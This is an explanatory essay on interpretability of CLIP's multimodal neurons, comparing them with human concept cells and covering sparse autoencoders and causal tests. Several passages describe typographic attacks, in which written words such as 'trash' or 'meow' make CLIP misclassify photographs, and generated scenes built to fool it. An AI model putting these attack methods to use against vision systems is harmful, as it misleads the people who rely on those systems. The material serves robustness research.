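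CLIP's training probably encourages the Trump neuron to respond weakly to people associated with him. A photograph of Mike Pence is more likely than a random photograph to have a caption that mentions Trump, so a weak activation helps CLIP match the photograph to its caption. But a medium activation is ambiguous. It could mean Pence or a poor view of Trump, and CLIP needs other neurons to distinguish the two.

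Human neurons like the Halle Berry one, which neuroscientists call concept cells, also respond to related subjects. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, studied 261 recorded units that each responded to more than one picture. They measured how closely two subjects are related by how often web pages mention them together. Pictures that excited the same unit were significantly more related than other pairs, and three measures of visual similarity couldn't explain the effect.

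Human neurons group related concepts less consistently. A neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated one, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one. One cell responded to two of the researchers running the experiment but not to a third. Another responded to Superman and Mr. Incredible, superheroes from different fictional universes. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T and his written name, and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the "Rocky" films and Stallone played Rocky. A fictional-universe neuron in CLIP would probably respond to the main character too.

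### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Neuroscientists disagree about the human cells. Some recent work attributes part of their behaviour to visual similarity between the pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this work showed each picture only once and set the threshold for a response at two standard deviations above baseline, whereas the 2005 study used five. They also argue that the responses, at 438 milliseconds, came too late to be part of seeing. Quian Quiroga has a stake as a discoverer of the cells, but a two-standard-deviation threshold does seem likely to produce false positives.

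In Feucht and Bau (2024), *Neuron Interpretation*, Sheridan Feucht calls it "a little bit weird" to compare CLIP's neurons with Halle Berry cells. Such features are less surprising in CLIP, given its training task, though Feucht is surprised that some are in single neurons. Feucht also notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper on Halle Berry cells, now doubts this line of research.

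Neurons that respond to a person's name are also rarer in the brain than the famous examples suggest. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture and only eight responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. They warned against concluding that any cell represents just one thing, partly because a session of about 90 pictures covers a tiny part of what a person knows. The evidence for selectivity is stronger in CLIP, since the Trump neuron stayed selective across millions of images.

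*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) tests whether stimuli that produce similar patterns of activity in a network also produce similar patterns in a brain scan. Networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, consistently matched the hippocampus better than networks trained on one kind of data. This supports a resemblance between whole patterns of activity but provides little evidence about single neurons. A scan averages over huge numbers of cells, and neighbouring cells in the hippocampus tend to respond to unrelated things, so a scan can't identify a concept cell.

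### Where the families run together

Goh and colleagues discuss the Spider-Man neuron among the person neurons, next to those for Jesus Christ and Hitler, but it would fit at least as well among the fictional universes, since Spider-Man is part of Marvel, which has its own neuron. The Jesus neuron could equally belong with the religion neurons, because it responds to crosses and crowns of thorns as well as to paintings of him and his written name. There are also neurons for Pokémon, Disney and Lego. Pokémon is both a fictional universe and a very large brand, and so, more or less, is Disney.

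These overlaps are mostly a matter of labeling, but researchers could test some of them by measuring a neuron's responses to images of many characters, logos and products from one franchise. If the neuron responded far more strongly to one character than to anything else, "person" would be the better label. Similar responses to many characters would suggest a universe, and stronger responses to logos and packaging would suggest a brand. Some neurons would surely fall between these categories.

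A neuron may also affect CLIP's output in more than one way. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied neurons in the final layer of larger CLIP ResNets. The pooling step after this layer has many attention heads, and each head uses a neuron's activation differently. Bu and Gandelsman split each neuron's contribution by head. One neuron responded most to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. The Pokémon neuron might similarly help with captions about the games through one head and captions about T-shirts through another, but nobody seems to have tested this.

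### People without a neuron

According to Goh and colleagues, CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Mike Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence.

This is to be expected because CLIP has too few neurons to dedicate one to every actor and senator. The final layer of RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons for everything the model recognises, from dogs to emotions. The human medial temporal lobe, where the concept cells are, has about a billion. By the estimate in Scientific American, up to a million of those may respond to a single concept, although the true number could be much smaller.

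A caption that names Pence can instead draw on the Trump neuron, and perhaps on neurons for American politics or older men, none of which is specific to him. The person neurons cover only a small and partly accidental selection of the people in CLIP's training data, so they are a poor guide to whom it can identify.

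## How well the categories hold and how abstract the neurons are

The families in the 2021 figure look equally well established, but Goh and colleagues studied only people, emotions and regions in detail.

| Family | Evidence beyond descriptions and selected images |
|---|---|
| People | Labelled images for the Trump neuron; a comparison of eleven public figures |
| Emotions | Labelled images for a mental illness neuron; lists of the neurons behind many emotion words; a check that raised activations by hand |
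| Regions | More than 400 labelled images for one Africa neuron; responses to country names and world maps |
| Art styles, fictional universes, holidays, brands | No detailed study of any neuron |

Even the detailed studies focused on very few neurons. A careful study of the Trump neuron provides only weak evidence about the Lady Gaga neuron, which the article mentions but doesn't examine.

The map test for region neurons would be worth copying for other kinds of neurons. An unlabelled world map contains no food, clothing, faces or writing, yet many region neurons respond to the right part of it, most strongly near distinctive coastlines such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in Australia. A weak response to part of a map can be spurious, so the researchers also look for responses to the same region on other maps and to the names of places there. A similar test for a Halloween neuron might use a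 calendar page for 31 October with no Halloween pictures on it.

Neurons also respond to or help represent concepts outside the family the researchers put them in. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map. A neuron for question marks helps represent "curious", and one for the years 2000 to 2012 helps represent "embarrassed". A family name is therefore best read as a description of a neuron's strongest responses.

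### Rendered words and their neighbours

If the neurons are abstract, images of two words with related meanings should produce similar activations even when the words look different. To test this, Goh and colleagues turned each word into a vector:

v(word) = a(word) − average of a over 10,000 English words

Here a(word) is the list of activations for an image of the word. The researchers then compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both images show black text on a white background. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52, the highest value the researchers saw for any word without "terror" in it, which is evidence of a real bias.

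Many of a word's neighbours in CLIP are related to it in meaning. Those of "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those of "xbox" include "Nintendo" and "Playstation". But "xbox" is also close to "Box" and "Lightbox", and "France" is close to "Francis" as well as "Paris", so CLIP's vectors seem to mix meaning with spelling. In a word embedding trained only on text, the neighbours of "France" included "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". The sum "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" works in some cases in CLIP, but only after the researchers mask the neurons that track spelling.

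These comparisons are all between words. They show that CLIP's image encoder extracts something like meaning from letters, but not that it represents the word "Paris" similarly to a photograph of Paris. Goh and colleagues thought that arithmetic with both words and pictures should be possible, but did not report testing it.

A related control is useful for single neurons. Researchers who explored RN50, a smaller CLIP model, wanted to find its neuron for Trump. They rendered "Trump", averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in the image, and looked for the highest value. This led them to a neuron that responds to text in general. So they rendered the meaningless string "eeeeee" as well and ranked the neurons by the difference:

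a("Trump") − a("eeeeee")

That removed the response to text in general and left more meaningful neurons. It doesn't remove the response to particular letters, since the two strings have no letters in common. "Tramp" would be a stricter control because it looks almost the same as "Trump" but means something else.

Some neurons respond to a meaning across languages, even though OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data to English. One "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". This seems to work only for words in the Latin alphabet. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the neuron for the matching region, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP mapped a word in such a script to its meaning.

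Other neurons in the same layer respond to spelling. The response of an "-ing" detector depends roughly on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. The detector works on rotated text and different font sizes, so it generalises over letter shapes but not over meaning. The researchers suspect such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read.

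### When the word overrides the picture

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is in the image. Goh and colleagues exploited this by writing text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing roughly 7 to 8% of the pixels. A simple classifier fitted to CLIP's features then chose "waste container" in 95.4% of cases when the text was "trash", and "piggy bank" in 36.4% when it was three dollar signs.

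The word "meow" is perhaps more informative, because it produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases even though it isn't the name of the category. This is good evidence that the text acts through an association rather than a match with the label. It is also evidence against the strongest claims for these neurons, since a model with a clean concept of a cat would not confuse the animal with the written word for its sound.

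Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, measured the conflict between a written word and its ink colour with the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "green" in red ink and have to name the ink colour. CLIP completed "The word is written in {} font" with one of 11 colour names. On a white background, 81.1% of its answers matched the word, 16.7% matched the ink colour, and the rest matched neither.

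CLIP can see colour, so its failure has another cause. When Arias and colleagues asked for the colour of a plain shape on a background, and neither was black, white or grey, it was right 83% of the time. When they put the Stroop words on coloured backgrounds, CLIP's answers shifted to the colour the word named 59.5% of the time, the background colour 38.0% and the ink colour 2.4%. None of the five prompts they tried in that setting raised the ink's share above 2.4%. CLIP may not understand the request. It learned from captions, and a picture of the word "green" presumably has a caption about green more often than one about red ink.

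Text misleads later models too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites results from a benchmark called SCAM, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision–language models by 26% on average.

CLIP processes written words and objects partly separately, at least in the versions that use a vision transformer. In these models, attention heads carry information from patches of the picture to a "class token", which becomes the output. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained simple classifiers on this token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They traced the information about the written word to at most 10.1% of the heads. Switching those heads off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06%,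 and reduced it by less than 1% on the same kind of pictures without such text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a similar division in five CLIP variants without using labels. Some heads mostly pick out objects, others pick out lettering on pictures that otherwise have little in common, and many fall in between. Suppressing the lettering heads raised accuracy by up to 46.9%.

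If CLIP handled a thing and its name in a single process, this kind of surgery would do far more damage. The two streams could still meet in a single neuron near the output, and something like this happens in RN50. One of its final neurons responds to both the word "you" and bloody wounds, because the last block of the network adds together a signal for the word and a signal for the wounds. The researchers who found it conjectured that a Trump neuron might likewise be the sum of a text detector and an image detector. That would be a less impressive abstraction than an idea of Trump that CLIP applies to whatever it sees. Their rough measurements suggest that most neurons get their content before the last block, so if such sums are common, they mostly happen earlier.

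Testing a neuron with the usual photograph, drawing and word can't distinguish these two possibilities, because both predict a response to all three. Unfamiliar depictions would be more informative. The Trump neuron responds to effigies and caricatures of him in many media, which supports the more abstract reading for pictures but doesn't show which reading explains the link to his written name.

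### Neurons with more than one concept

In the small sample that Goh and colleagues graded, 18% of neurons responded to several unrelated things. Some of these combinations look suspicious: one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The researchers call these neurons "conjoined". The concepts overlap superficially in spelling, and each then extends from that overlap to a separate set of pictures.

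They offer a few possible explanations. The overlap could be left over from early in training, when CLIP couldn't yet distinguish the words, or CLIP might still confuse them in some conditions, such as very large type. Sharing a neuron might also be an efficient way to store many concepts. The overlap could also be a coincidence, since any two concepts have many facets that might match.

The problem looks worse in vision transformers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied what each neuron contributes to the output by way of the attention heads in later layers. In simplified form, the contribution of neuron n to image I is

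φ_n(I) = Σ_h Σ_i p_i(I) · a_i^h(I) · v_n^h

where p_i is the neuron's activation at patch i, a_i^h is the attention that head h pays to that patch, and v_n^h is the fixed direction in which that head pushes the output when the neuron is active. The output space is the one CLIP shares between images and text, so they could describe each neuron's overall direction as a sum of a few words or phrases.

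Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, which suggests specialization, but the descriptions often named several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Whether such concepts count as unrelated depends somewhat on how broadly one defines a topic. For one neuron, the words included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the phrases included a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. These could all belong to a topic like luxury, but the neck folds of a bullmastiff, also on the list, seem not to fit.

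Bu and Gandelsman applied the same idea to the ResNet models, which are closer to the one in the 2021 study. If a neuron stands for one thing, it should arguably always push CLIP's output in the same direction, with varying strength. So they replaced each neuron's contribution with its best single direction and measured accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories. RN50x16's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Two directions per neuron gave 69.0%, and four gave 70.0%. In the larger RN50x64, using one direction per neuron lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 71.0%.

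Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and an attention head didn't reduce accuracy at all. This more or less follows from the arithmetic, because for a given neuron n and head h, the vector v_n^h in the formula doesn't depend on the image. The image can only change how far the output moves along that vector. A whole neuron's effect is summed over many heads, which attend to different places, so its direction can vary between images.

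A neuron whose effect fits a single direction can still respond to several concepts, though. Bu and Gandelsman found that their pairs "remain polysemantic", and the transformer neurons that mix ships with cars also fit one direction well. The drop from 70.7% to 66.9% therefore measures how much a neuron's effect varies, and is only weak evidence of how many things activate it.

### What sparse autoencoders add

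If concepts don't line up with neurons, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a combination of a few entries from a long list of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j

Here d_j is the direction for feature j, f_j(x) is the feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the f_j at zero. Researchers hope each feature will respond to one concept, even if the original neurons mix several.

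In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues tested this on a CLIP vision transformer. They used a separate vision model to measure how similar the images that activate each unit are, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. The best original unit in each layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored up to 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original units. In a separate study, 71 people judged which of two sets of images looked more uniform, and their majority votes agreed with the score 79.0% of the time.

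The comparison probably overstates the autoencoder's advantage over the 2021 neurons. The original units were coordinates of the transformer's residual stream, the running total that its layers add to. Almost any image gives such a coordinate some value, so a weighted average over all images includes many unrelated ones. RN50x4's final neurons output zero for many images and seem much easier to interpret, but nobody appears to have scored them this way.

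There are also doubts about sparse autoencoders themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network was frozen at or near random values. On language models, the partly frozen versions scored almost the same as the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On CLIP, too, the difference between trained and random features was not always sharp. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that some features don't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, though the stable features carry most of the useful signal. A clean-looking "anime" feature would be more convincing if it appeared in several runs and beat a random baseline.

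### Which neurons recur across models

Recurrence is also a reasonable test of the original neurons, because a neuron that appears in every CLIP model is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The Trump and Australia neurons appear in every model, but many others vary. For example, RN50x4 has neurons for three parts of Africa, while other models sometimes have only one for the whole continent.

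Broad families of neurons may be more stable across models than the individual neurons in them. The share of neurons whose top five words were all geographic stayed between 2% and 4% in the other CLIP models, although the regions differed. The exploration of RN50 found neurons for Trump, Buddha, hats and letters, much like those in RN50x4. Goh and colleagues also looked at an early version of CLIP that learned to predict the text of captions instead of matching captions with images. Its features seemed "pretty similar", so the neurons probably don't depend on the matching task, and learning from captions may be enough to produce them.

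There is little evidence about how well the categories hold for art styles, fictional universes, holidays and brands. The article doesn't report, for example, whether every model has a Star Wars neuron.

### Whether CLIP uses the neurons

A neuron can respond to a concept without much affecting what CLIP does with that concept. Dataset examples and labelled images show only that the neuron's activity correlates with the concept. To show that CLIP uses the neuron, researchers have to connect it to an output.

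Goh and colleagues built a deliberately minimal ImageNet classifier that relied on about three neurons per category. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far better than the 0.5% expected from random guessing. The choice of neurons also made sense, with bird neurons counting towards "magpie" and "bald eagle", and dog neurons towards "Siberian husky". The classifier shows that a few neurons hold information in an easily usable form. But the researchers fitted it themselves, so CLIP may combine those neurons quite differently when it matches pictures with captions.

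Changing a neuron's activation and watching the output gives stronger evidence. The 2021 team did this on blank images for the top neuron behind each emotion word shown. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested this much more widely, forcing one unit at a time to a high value and recording which of 5,000 words CLIP then favoured. In the deeper layers, about 10–15% of features had a strong, focused effect, including one that made CLIP favour "dragon" almost exclusively. In a sample of a quarter of the units in one layer, steering features could make CLIP favour about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for the original neurons. Much of that difference arises because the autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons. Joseph and colleagues found similar proportions of steerable units in both.

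The neurons' odd associations can affect CLIP's output. Gandelsman and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to fool the model. They picked neurons that help to distinguish two categories, collected unrelated words attached to those neurons, and had an image generator draw scenes containing the things those words describe. On average, 22.7 out of 100 such pictures of dogs made CLIP choose "deer", compared with 0.3 when they picked neurons at random. For other pairs of categories, only 5% to 8% of the pictures fooled CLIP.

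The opposite experiment, removing a neuron, is harder to interpret because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a whole layer's activations with averages, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they removed only the layer's contributions through later attention heads, so that later layers could not compensate, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

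Compensation should be less of a problem in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, because only the pooling step and a projection follow it. Redundancy could still hide a neuron's role, so researchers testing the Pokémon neuron should silence it alone and then together with related neurons, and compare the scores for captions about Pokémon with those for other captions. They could test the parental-status neuron the same way. If silencing it barely changed the scores for captions about mothers and fathers, any effect of a child's drawing in the background on those scores would have to come through other neurons.
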